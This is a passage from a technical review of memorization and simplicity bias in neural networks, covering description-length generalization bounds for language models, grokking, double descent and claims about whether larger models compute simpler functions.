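*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first work to test the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites its results as further support. The survey also says that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data sets, and that memorization may make a model worse when many labels are wrong. According to *SoK* (2023), an overview, a network is likely to memorize every case from the rare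 end of the distribution, but only some of them noticeably affect any test case. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare cases also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

### A looser guarantee with a lower true error

A small change makes the 1,024 labels satisfy Feldman's premises. Suppose inputs that share their first 11 bits form a group, giving 2,048 groups of equal size. Every input in 32 of these groups breaks the rule and no other input does, so the rule's true error is exactly 1/64. A training set of 1,024 random inputs would contain examples from about 13 of the 32 groups. A learner that stores these 13 groups as exceptions labels all their members correctly, including those it has never seen.

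Listing 13 groups out of 2,048 takes 110 bits, so the hypothesis has about 170 bits with the rule and a count.

| Hypothesis | Total code, bits | True error | Guaranteed true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 179 | 1.56% | 7.5% |
| Rule and 13 stored groups | 170 | 0.93% | 11.2% |

Storing the exceptions shortens the total code and removes two-fifths of the true error, but it raises the error bound by almost 4 percentage points. The bound still holds for both hypotheses. For example, a true error of 0.93% is below the bound of 11.2%. The bound is misleading only if a learner uses it to decide how much to store.

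Feldman shows that a tighter proof would not solve this problem. An upper bound that makes no assumption about the frequencies must hold even if every case seen once is an outlier that never returns. Storing such outliers gains nothing, so the bound can't reflect any benefit from storing cases seen once, even when they do return. A bound that takes the frequencies as known doesn't help either, because the learner's difficulty is that it doesn't have them.

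### Bounds for language models

For a large neural network, the direct calculation gives a useless bound because the weights take far too many bits to describe for the amount of training data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) by training networks that have a short description from the start.

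SubLoRA starts from random weights, which the receiver can regenerate from a seed. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers, w. Multiplying w by a fixed random matrix gives the entries of small matrices, whose products are the changes to the weights. The sender transmits only w, after rounding its entries and compressing them with arithmetic coding.

The bound requires a loss with a limited range, but a language model's loss has no upper limit, because a token given almost no probability can take any number of bits. They therefore mix the model's prediction with a small share of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With about 50,000 possible tokens and a share of 1%, no token takes more than about 22 bits. They treat each document as one independent case and use the square-root form of the bound, with the range of the loss as a multiplier.

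The results are for a network with 124 million parameters and the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2. Guessing at random takes 15.62 bits per token.

| Training method | Guarantee, bits per token | Loss on held-out text, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The ordinary network predicts new text far better than the compressed network, which often writes ungrammatical text, but only the compressed network has a non-vacuous generalization bound.

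Lotfi and colleagues then applied SubLoRA to larger networks with the same training text, and concluded that larger models are more compressible and have better guarantees. The four larger networks, of 354 to 849 million parameters, had guarantees between 11.95 and 12.10 bits per token, all slightly below the smallest network's 12.12, but the guarantees didn't improve steadily with size. The bound on how often the right token is missing from the model's 100 most likely got slightly worse, rising from 58.3% to between 58.4% and 59.3%. They had tuned the smallest network most thoroughly, so the larger ones could probably do better, and they say the mechanism behind their finding is unclear. The finding concerns networks trained under SubLoRA's restriction, so it is limited evidence about the size of ordinary models.

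In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof uses a result for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. Because there are far more tokens (9 billion or 1.2 trillion) than documents, the bound can stay useful with a much longer model description. Rounding the weights of an ordinary pretrained model is then enough to get a useful guarantee.

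In these results, the guarantees get looser as the models grow. The bounds for three GPT-2 models of 124, 355 and 774 million parameters were 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits per token. For Meta's Llama 2 models, with weights rounded to 2 bits, they were 4.28 at 7 billion parameters, 4.51 at 13 billion and 6.39 at 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The larger Llama models fit the text better, but the extra length of their weights loosens the bound by more than the better fit tightens it. At 2 bits each, 70 billion weights add only 0.12 bits per token to the total code for 1.2 trillion tokens, but they enter the bound under a square root, where they add about 4 bits per token if the loss has a range of 20 bits.

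Storing more separate cases can worsen a model's guarantee. A Markov chain predicts each token from a table of which tokens followed the same few preceding ones. Its guarantee improved from 11.3 bits with no preceding token to 10.5 with one, then worsened to 15.3 with two and 22.4 with four because the table grows quickly. With the same numbers of preceding tokens, a GPT-2 network's guarantee improved steadily from 13.9 to 7.9 bits.

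The token-level guarantee limits the expected loss if the source drew a new next token after each context in the training text. It doesn't cover new contexts. Storing the capital of Australia would reduce this loss, because a new draw after "the capital of Australia is" would usually give Canberra again. A misprint would probably not recur, so storing it wouldn't help. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative because most contexts allow many continuations. An estimate of it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks, but that comparison covered only four sizes of GPT-2.

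### Whether compression discards the stored exceptions

A guarantee for a compressed model covers the original's stored exceptions only if they survive compression. The follow-up study tested this by training some GPT-2 models from scratch on integer sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions, and others on random sequences of the same integers. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the structured ones. The researchers relate this to an earlier finding by Jin and colleagues that smaller models can keep the ability to learn from examples in their input while losing the ability to recall facts.

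The experiment supports the idea that exceptions are lost first, but not conclusively. Each model learned only one kind of sequence, so no model had to keep a rule and its exceptions in the same weights. The random sequences also consisted entirely of exceptions, so they are more like the random labels than like a text with occasional arbitrary facts.

A model with 2-bit weights can hold at most 2 bits of information per parameter, whatever the method. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, so rounding the weights of a model that full to 2 bits would lose at least 44% of what it had stored. The study of Llama 2 doesn't report which facts the rounded models lost, and a model trained on ordinary text may not be full of isolated cases to begin with.

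SubLoRA discards far more than exceptions. The gap between 10.53 and 4.35 bits per token is too large to come from rare facts alone, and the ungrammatical output shows that the SubLoRA network also failed to learn common patterns. SubLoRA's guarantee is therefore not evidence that the ordinary network stored little.

Sometimes discarding stored cases loses nothing. In the modular arithmetic experiments of DeMoss and colleagues, networks trained with suitable regularization first memorized the training cases, then shrank in compressed size as they learned a rule covering all of them. The cases were exceptions only until the networks learned that rule. Networks without regularization stayed large and never generalized. Feldman proves that when the exceptions are real and rare subgroups recur, any method that limits memorization, including model compression, raises the error above the best achievable.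 He expects the increase to fall mostly on the rarest groups, which matches what other researchers had measured.

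## What networks store as data grows: the bias compared with the outcome

The phrase "simplicity bias" can refer to a learner's preference or to its outcome. The preference is how strongly the learner favours some functions over others before it has seen any data, and the outcome is the function it computes after training. A network that has stored many exceptions has a complex outcome, but it may still have had a strong preference for simple functions, because the outcome also depends on the data, particularly how much of it there is.

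### How a fixed preference leads to more complex functions

Marty and colleagues describe an idealized learner that always picks the function p with the shortest two-part code. For N training cases, averaged over all the data sets of that size the source could produce, it minimizes

L(p) + N · d(p).

L(p) is the length of the model part. The excess loss d(p) is the average number of extra bits p needs for a new label, compared with a code based on the true probabilities. Because L(p) doesn't depend on N, a complex function C replaces a simpler function S once N exceeds

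N* = (L(C) − L(S)) / (d(S) − d(C)).

The model part of the chosen function can never shrink as N grows. Suppose p₁ is the best choice for N₁ cases and p₂ for a larger number N₂. Then

L(p₁) + N₁d(p₁) ≤ L(p₂) + N₁d(p₂), and
L(p₂) + N₂d(p₂) ≤ L(p₁) + N₂d(p₁).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives d(p₂) ≤ d(p₁), and the first inequality then requires L(p₂) ≥ L(p₁). The learner can move to longer functions even though its preference, the code for functions, stays the same.

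The excess loss is measured on new cases, so the idealized learner stores only exceptions that recur. Suppose a text mentions a million arbitrary facts like the capital of Australia, and the i-th most common fact has a share of the mentions proportional to 1/i. Storing a fact takes 30 bits and saves 6.6 bits each time the fact is mentioned, so it reduces the total description length after about 4.5 mentions. The table compares this learner with one that counts every model bit twice.

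| Mentions in the training text | Facts stored, model bits count once | Facts stored, model bits count double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15,300 | 7,600 |
| 10 million | 153,000 | 76,000 |

The learner that counts model bits double has the stronger bias toward simplicity, yet after 10 million mentions it has stored five times as many facts as the other learner has after 1 million. The number of stored facts reflects the difference in bias only when both learners have the same data.

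### The preference before any training

A preference for some functions over others amounts to a code for functions. If a network with random weights computes the function f with probability P(f), that code gives f a length of −log₂ P(f) bits. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured these probabilities on a problem small enough to sample, in which each function gives a yes or no answer for every string of 7 bits. There are 128 such strings and therefore 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38.

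They drew random weights 100 million times for a network of 10 layers with 40 units each, and recorded the function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity, K, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings that repeat earlier patterns. They also varied the spread of the random weights, because a wider spread weakens this type of network's preference for simple functions.

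With the narrow spread, a standard deviation of 1, P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which nearly cancels that fall, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there are so many more complex functions than simple ones that random weights nearly always gave a complex one.

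Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings until they made no errors, starting from 1,000 different sets of random weights, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing on the test strings. On simple target functions, the networks with the narrow spread made far fewer errors than those with the wide spread. The narrow-spread networks typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the wide-spread networks learned a more complex one. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

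To predict the outcome for a training set of m cases, they multiply the probability that a random network has complexity K by (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the error rate of the best functions of that complexity, averaged over a handful of them. The first factor describes the network and doesn't change with m, and the second depends only on the data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with the same form as the objective above. Suppose a simple function is wrong on one input in 16, and the target function is always correct but takes 10 more bits to describe. Each training case penalizes the simple function by −log₂(15/16), or 0.093 bits, so the target becomes more probable after about 107 cases.

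The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for several targets and training set sizes. As m grew, the complexity of the learned functions gathered around that of the target. The networks with the wide spread began with functions more complex than the target, so more data made their learned functions simpler. The proof above doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the single function with the shortest total code. A trained network behaves more like a random draw, and complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

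A network can represent complex functions without preferring them. In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further hardly changed the error of networks strongly biased toward simple functions, while the error of a learner with no preference rose in proportion to the limit.

The most direct evidence about exceptions comes from their experiments on MNIST. They trained networks on 1,000 images until the networks reproduced every label, first with the true labels, then with a quarter of them corrupted, and then with half corrupted. Each network had the same architecture and distribution of starting weights every time, so its bias stayed the same while the number of corrupted labels it stored rose from none to as many as 500. As the corruption increased, the strongly biased network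 lost much of its advantage over the weakly biased one.

These results come from small systems. On the images, Mingard and colleagues had to use a different measure of complexity and could not compute the factor that depends on the data, so they rely on the resemblance to the 7-bit problem. They set out to explain why large networks generalize at all, and they think biases added by training account for much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4. We therefore can't tell from their measurements how strongly a language model prefers simple functions.

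### When a network starts to memorize watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether the objective predicts the amount of data at which a network begins to memorize. Their task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. Each image offers three clues:

- The shape of the digit gives the right answer, except that the experimenters flip a chosen share of the labels at random.
- The digit's colour depends on the label and on which of two environments the image belongs to. In one environment low digits are green and high digits red, and in the other the colours are reversed.
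- A column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge is a watermark, drawn from a bank of K random patterns that belongs to the image's environment.

A network that has memorized which patterns belong to which environment can determine the label from the watermark and colour together, without using the digit. No rule determines which environment a pattern belongs to, so the network must store 2K separate facts, each of which applies to about one image in 2K.

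In one experiment, three-quarters of the images came from the same environment, and there were no flipped labels or watermarks. Colour alone predicts 75% of the labels, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. The digit leaves none but is harder to learn, so the objective predicts that a network will use colour when it has little data and the digit when it has more. In the other experiment, the environments were equally common, 15% of labels were flipped, and each watermark bank had 50 patterns. Colour alone doesn't help predict the label here. The digit leaves 0.61 bits per label, and the watermark and colour together leave none, so the objective predicts that a network will switch from the digit to the memorized patterns as data grows. The trained networks made both switches at about the predicted amounts of data. In the second experiment, more data therefore led the network to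 replace a rule that works in any environment with memorized patterns that would fail in a new one.

To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues estimated a model cost for each clue. For each one, they built a data set in which they shuffled the other clues, so that only that clue could predict the label. They then trained networks from scratch on larger and larger samples. The model cost was the area between the loss curve on new images and the curve's final level, so a clue that a network learns from a few examples has a low model cost. They also computed this area for partly trained networks, because a network may learn a rough version of the digit shapes first. For the data cost, they multiplied N by the loss on the original mixture of images. The watermark patterns add to the model cost because they recur in new images.

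Marty and colleagues compared these predictions with small networks of two hidden layers, 256 units each, trained on all the clues at once. To see which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point is the amount of data at which shuffling one clue starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. They repeated this while varying the share of flipped labels, the balance of the environments, and the number of patterns per bank. The Pearson correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

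A larger bank should delay the switch to memorizing, because it adds bits to the model without changing how many bits memorizing saves per label. Suppose storing a pattern takes 33 bits, 32 for its pixels and 1 for its environment. Increasing both banks from 25 to 50 patterns adds 50 patterns in total, or 1,650 bits. At 0.61 bits saved per label, the switch then comes about 2,700 images later. Marty and colleagues also write in their text that larger banks delay the switch, but in the caption of their chart of these results they write that it comes earlier. The caption is probably a mistake, since it contradicts the formula.

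The correlation is strong evidence that the trade-off between model cost and data cost determines which clue a network uses. It is weaker evidence that networks minimize a code length defined independently of them, because the model cost is measured on networks of the same kind, trained in the same way, and so reflects how quickly they learn each clue on its own. The experiment shows that these learning speeds predict which clue will dominate when all are present.

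The candidate functions in the calculation also use separate clues, so the predicted function drops one clue completely when it adopts another. The trained networks changed over gradually, and Marty and colleagues suggest that the networks used both clues near the switching point. The researchers kept the networks and the task small because every point on a learning curve requires a new training run. All the patterns in a bank are also equally common, so they become worth storing at about the same time. By contrast, a language model learns facts from ordinary text roughly in order of frequency.

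Marty and colleagues also note that with very few cases, memorizing them may be the shortest description available. In the example of 1,024 labels, this holds for about the first 57. A learner may therefore store individual cases at first because it has too few to support a rule, and later store exceptions because it has seen them often enough. Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to shorten the description of the model needed for complex functions, because the weights already contain some of the necessary structure. A pretrained network would then switch to such functions with less data. The preference thus depends on the architecture, the training method and the starting weights together.

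### Complexity that rises and then falls

The complexity of the outcome can also change while the data stay the same. DeMoss and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training cases and only much later begins to answer new cases correctly. They trained small transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). Each operation has 12,769 possible equations, and the networks trained on 20% of them for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division.

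To measure a network's complexity, DeMoss and colleagues approximate each weight matrix using only its strongest components, round the numbers, and compress the result with bzip2. An automated search tries different degrees of approximation and rounding and keeps the smallest file that preserves the training loss to within a tolerance.

In the networks trained with regularization, the estimate rose during memorization and fell once they learned the rule. The regularization combined weight decay, random noise added to the weights during training, and a penalty on matrices with many strong components. The noise prevents the weights from storing information in very fine detail, which weight decay alone allows. Networks trained with only weight decay also generalized, but they were less compressible.

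For the addition task, the 2,554 training answers take 6.8 bits each to encode without a model, or about 17,400 bits in total. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder would be far shorter, so a learner that minimized total code length would choose the rule. The regularized networks reached the rule only after storing the cases, and the unregularized ones never reached it. The outcome therefore depends on training length and regularization as well as the size of the data set. Marty and colleagues ended training once the loss had not improved for three passes through the data, which would leave no time for a late change from stored cases to the rule.

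The result also depends on a good enough compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 directly to the weights, the file size barely changed during training. Rounding without simplifying the matrices gave estimates about twice as large. For addition and subtraction, it also missed the rise and fall in complexity in the networks trained with weight decay alone. Someone using either method might have concluded that generalizing networks are as complex as memorizing ones.

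Even the best estimates are rough. The standard tolerance was a loss of 1. If this is in natural units, as is usual, it equals 1.4 bits per answer, about a fifth of the 6.8 bits an answer takes with no model. A compressed file could therefore lose part of what the network had memorized and still be within the tolerance. The rise and fall persisted at other tolerances, however. All the files were too large to give a useful generalization bound, which DeMoss and colleagues attribute to large networks and small data sets. One rule covers every case in these tasks, so the experiments don't test whether a regularized network keeps true exceptions.

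### Whether training minimizes a code length

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the training data without counting the bits in the weights, so a network need not behave like a learner that minimizes total code length. The transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on odd and even strings missed the short solution even when the objective did count those bits. A much simpler network that only had to copy its input also missed the short solution. The prior over its weights should have had peaks at several values, but it collapsed into a single broad peak.

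Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. These networks already predicted a simple artificial language almost exactly, so training did not have to find a good solution. The researchers then trained them further with gradient descent. The table shows the length of the weights under the paper's encoding, and how far the loss on new strings exceeded the best possible loss.

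| Language | Bits before | Bits after | Excess loss before | Excess loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 274 | 5,524 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| The same, then as many c's | 599 | 20,043 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Matched parentheses | 148 | 4,876 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

These runs had no regularization. Adding standard penalties on the size of the weights didn't prevent the drift and gave a higher loss on new strings in all three languages. So ordinary training doesn't keep a network's description short, even when it starts short. But the large increases in length are weak evidence about stored exceptions. The code writes each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 is short and 1117/50,000 is long, and almost any small adjustment to a weight with a short fraction makes it much longer. Most of the added bits are probably needless precision, since the loss on new strings hardly changed.

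Abudy and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random and keeps those with the best scores, on languages that included a tiny fragment of English. For that fragment, when the score was the training loss alone, with a cap on network size, the search produced a 2,625-bit network that predicted the training sentences 4% better than the true grammar does, but new sentences 39% worse. When the score also included the length of the network, the search produced a 414-bit network that was 2% worse than the grammar on new sentences. The data and the search method were the same, so the stronger preference for short networks accounts for the difference. However, the languages and networks are very small, and gradient descent can't minimize this score because the weights are written as fractions, whose length doesn't change smoothly.

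The objection limits how well a code length can predict when a network will switch from one function to another. It doesn't support inferring a weak preference for simplicity from many stored exceptions. Whether or not training minimizes a code length, the same network, with starting weights drawn from the same distribution, stored no corrupted MNIST labels in one run and hundreds in another because the labels were different.

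Training may favour networks with short descriptions even when it isn't designed to. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the size of the region of weight space where networks behave almost like a given trained network. If that region contains a fraction v of the starting distribution, the bits-back argument gives the network a description length of about −log₂ v bits. Training will therefore favour short descriptions if its probability of ending up in a region is roughly proportional to the region's size. Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions, so they had longer descriptions. The description length of language models also grew as they trained.

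Their numbers are very rough. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate the probability at one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. That is 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of an ordinary storage format. The method tends to underestimate the size of the region, which makes the description look too long. They also think real training probably doesn't draw networks exactly in proportion to their probability given the data, and they prefer a weaker claim about the relative sizes of whole low-loss regions.

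How closely training resembles drawing weights at random from those that fit the data may depend on the amount of data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how many settings of a network's weights fit every training image, and how accurate those settings typically are on test images. They used networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and trained on 30, 300 or 600 images. Gradient-based training gave better test accuracy than a typical random setting that fits the training images, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of images grew. It seems that the optimizer adds a bias when there is little data, and that the architecture explains more of the outcome as data grows. Even 600 images is far less data than a language model is trained on.

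Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that, with reasonable settings, the weights that gradient descent settles into locally follow a tempered Bayesian posterior, adjusted for which weights training can easily reach. Tempering changes how much the data count relative to the prior, so a bit used to describe the data no longer counts the same as a bit used to describe the model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a temperature proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, divided by the product of the batch size and the number of training cases. The derivation assumes small steps, small batches, and gradient noise that varies slowly with the weights.

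A smaller learning rate should lower the temperature, which gives the data more weight and makes a network more likely to store rare exceptions, even with the same architecture and data. Comparing the biases of two networks would then require matching their training settings as well as their data.

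## Claims that larger models are simpler

Researchers disagree about what happens to a network's preference for simple functions as the network grows. The case for a weaker preference starts from memorization and has four steps:

1. Larger models store more exceptions.
2. Each stored exception makes a model more complex.
3. Larger models therefore compute more complex functions.
4. Larger models therefore have a weaker bias toward simplicity.

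Other researchers argue that larger models have a stronger bias toward simplicity, or even that they compute simpler functions. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different bits when they measure description length.

### From stored exceptions to a weaker bias

Measurements support the claim that larger models can store more. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports experiments on one-layer and twelve-layer transformers trained on data with no statistical structure. The amount a model could memorize grew in proportion to its number of parameters, and larger models memorized a given sequence earlier in training. Morris and colleagues found similar scaling on random strings. In their models, which had 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, capacity stayed between 3.0 and 4.2 bits per parameter at 32-bit precision.

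But capacity is only an upper limit, and what a model stores also depends on its data and how long it trains. Developers often train larger models on more text, so comparisons between published models mix the effects of model size and amount of data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* found that memorization rises with model size, but that a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a higher memorization rate.

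*TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy and memorization, used the same training recipe for Pythia language models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, with training sets of 20 to 3,268 examples. Models of every size learned the learnable part of the data and memorized the rest, and size mostly changed how fast they did so. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest model could hold about 250 million bits, or 77,000 bits for each example in the largest set, so capacity probably wasn't a constraint. Models trained on trillions of tokens have far less capacity per token, so in that setting a larger model will store more.

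Whether a stored exception makes the model more complex depends on what is measured. For the 1,024 labels, adding the list of 16 exceptions raises the model part from 60 to 176 bits, and storing every label with probability 1 raises the regret from 0 to 118.9 bits for a learner that starts with the rule. But the two-part total and the prequential total for a first pass hardly change. The excess over test loss rises only if the exceptions appear again, and in that case storing them also shortens the total. This step of the argument therefore works only if complexity means the model part or the regret.

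A larger model can be simpler even when only the model part of the description is counted, because the number of exceptions depends on which rules the model has found. Suppose again that the 16 exceptions all begin with the same six bits. A small network that misses this pattern needs 176 bits for the first rule and a list of the exceptions. A larger network that finds the second rule needs about 60 bits, 50 for the first rule and 10 for the second. Both networks reproduce all 1,024 labels, so a test that only checks whether a model reproduces its training data would count 16 memorized exceptions in each. Huang and colleagues' experiments make this case realistic, since only their larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

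The last step, inferring a weak preference from a complex outcome, has a further problem when the models differ in size. A network with room for only 100 bits can store the rule and its error rate but not the list of exceptions, so it will leave the exceptions out however weak its preference for short functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a hard limit on what a model can represent a restriction bias, and a preference among the functions it can represent a soft inductive bias. Simplicity bias is a soft bias, so a small network's failure to store something is poor evidence of it.

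A weight λ on every model bit can express the strength of the preference. Suppose each of the 16 exceptions appears r times in the data. Storing the list adds 115.6λ to the score the learner minimizes and subtracts 118.9r, so the learner stores the exceptions if λ is less than about 1.03r. With λ = 1 it stores them after one appearance, and with λ = 5 after five. The number of appearances a model needs before it stores a fact would therefore measure its preference, provided that it has enough room. Pan and colleagues found a cutoff of 508 occurrences in a small language model, but a lack of room may explain it, so it doesn't mean that the model's λ was about 500.

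*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence for a weakening preference. It separates the influences that make a model keep or forget a memorized passage, and finds that further training and weight decay both push a model to forget, but less strongly as models grow. In the largest models, weight decay slightly favoured memorization on average. Weight decay is a standard way to push a network toward simpler functions, so this is what one would expect if the bias weakened with size. However, this evidence covers only some of the sources of the bias. The memorized passages may also include text that recurs often, which even a learner with a fairly strong preference for short models would store.

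### A stronger bias as a hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that deep networks are biased toward simple fits to the data, and "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Their broader thesis is that networks trained on different data for different purposes are coming to represent the world in the same way. They suggest that simplicity bias keeps larger networks from differing more from one another by steering each toward the simplest fit, even though a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

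Huh and colleagues measure agreement between two networks by finding, for each item in a data set, the items that each network represents as most similar to it, and checking how far the two sets overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models on pairs of images and captions, although the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026), which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses, challenges the thesis on technical grounds.

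Growing agreement between networks' representations would not establish a growing simplicity bias, because Huh and colleagues offer two other explanations for it. A network that has to solve more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, and a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best one. Their simplicity hypothesis concerns networks that fit the same data, so the data part is the same for all of them and only the model part can differ. The hypothesis would gain support if larger networks had shorter model parts at equal training loss. Regret would be a less suitable test because it also includes bits from poor predictions early in training.

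### Larger models with zero training error

As a network grows, its error on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The second fall begins near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can fit all its training data. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (2019) argues from this pattern that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones.

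Hubinger's argument applies to models trained on the same data that reach zero training error. Since they all fit the training data equally well, a larger model that generalizes better must do so because training selected a better function from those that fit. If training roughly prefers simple functions, the larger model has found a simpler one. Hubinger accepts that below the size needed to reach zero training error, larger models can certainly be more complex.

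He also doubts that the claim holds for Kolmogorov complexity, because trained weights contain a lot of noise, which a program that prints the weights would have to reproduce. He suspects that the larger models would come out simpler if one could count only their "essential complexity". DeMoss and colleagues attempt such a count by coarsening the weights before compressing them.

If the training loss is zero, the data part is empty, so the model part equals the total two-part code. The regret also equals the whole prequential code, because the final network needs no bits for the training labels. A shorter model part for the larger model, measured after removing the noise, would confirm Hubinger's claim. Every model with zero training loss reproduces every exception in its training data, so the larger model can't owe any extra complexity to reproducing more exceptions. It can only be more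 complex if its rules are longer or leave more cases to store separately.

Hubinger infers simplicity from generalization without measuring it, which weakens his argument. If "simple" just means whatever makes a model generalize, his conclusion is true by definition. Someone replying to his essay pointed out that people use the word for two properties, smoothness and short description. A random walk is smooth but takes many bits to describe, while a tall square wave is not smooth but has a short description. Penalizing large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, and rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. Larger networks might therefore generalize better because they are smoother, with no change in their description length.

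Another reply is that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. If training stops when error on held-out data stops improving, that error falls steadily as models get larger. But the larger models may do better because they fit the data better, and Hubinger's argument applies only if the models fit the data equally well.

Language models trained on huge corpora don't meet his condition. Morris and colleagues found that double descent begins when the data contain more bits than the model can store. Encoding a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with the predictions of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 41 trillion bits, according to the fitted loss formula from the section on compression. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can store about 1.5 trillion bits, less than 4% of the corpus. Storing all of it would take about 11 trillion parameters. The model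 is therefore far below the interpolation threshold, and below the threshold Hubinger expects that larger models can be more complex. A model trained further on a few thousand examples, as in the TRAP experiments, can easily be above the threshold for those examples.

### Flexible models that prefer simple functions

A more modest claim is that a model able to represent very complex functions can still prefer simple ones. Wilson defends this claim, as do Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Both use polynomials with a penalty that grows with the degree of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, such a polynomial fits them with a straight line, because higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. In Wilson's example, a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty did as well as or better than polynomials of degree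 2 and degree 15 without it at every sample size tested.

Code lengths explain why the extra terms do little harm. Suppose the data determine each coefficient to within 0.01. If the code is designed for coefficients around 1 in size, each takes about 6.6 bits on average, so a polynomial of degree 15 takes 106 bits and one of degree 150 takes about 1,000. If the code is instead designed for the coefficient of degree j to be around 2^(−j), the first coefficient takes 6.6 bits, the second 5.6, and those beyond the tenth almost nothing. Both polynomials then take about 26 bits. The number of parameters has almost no effect on the model part when the code is designed for most of them to be close to zero.

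Goldblum and colleagues combined GoogLeNet, a small image classifier that does well on small data sets, with ViT-B/16, a larger one that does better on ImageNet. A number c set the weight of the larger network in the combined prediction, and a penalty on c favoured the smaller network. The combination did well on both small and large data sets. This shows that flexibility and a preference for simplicity are compatible, but the researchers added the preference by hand, so the result doesn't show what ordinary training does as networks grow.

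Wilson also describes a case where the number of stored exceptions rises while the model's flexibility and general preference for simple functions stay the same. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose preferences among functions are explicit, can fit the CIFAR-10 images with no training error even when some labels are wrong. As more labels are altered, its accuracy on new images falls steadily, and the probability it assigned to the training labels before training also falls. The negative logarithm of that probability is a total code length, so the code for the data gets longer as the number of wrong labels grows.

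Wilson then goes further and claims that larger networks have a stronger preference for compressible functions, and that after training they can be stored in less memory than smaller ones. His main evidence is the effective dimensionality, which estimates how many of a network's parameters the data have determined. It is

N_eff = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + α),

where the λ_i measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions around the trained weights, and α is a constant that sets what counts as sharp. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01, the sum is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.01, or about 1.9, so the data have determined roughly two of the three directions. The others can vary freely. In the variational code, weights that training leaves undetermined take almost no bits, so a low effective dimensionality suggests a short model part.

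As researchers widened the image classifier ResNet-18, its effective dimensionality on CIFAR-100 rose until the network could fit the training data, and then fell. Wilson's explanation is that larger networks have many more flat solutions, in which the weights can vary without much effect on the loss. These solutions take up a larger share of the possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. In Scherlis and Belrose's terms, a larger share is a shorter description. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks seem to prefer compressible functions, and he notes that one can construct flat solutions that generalize badly.

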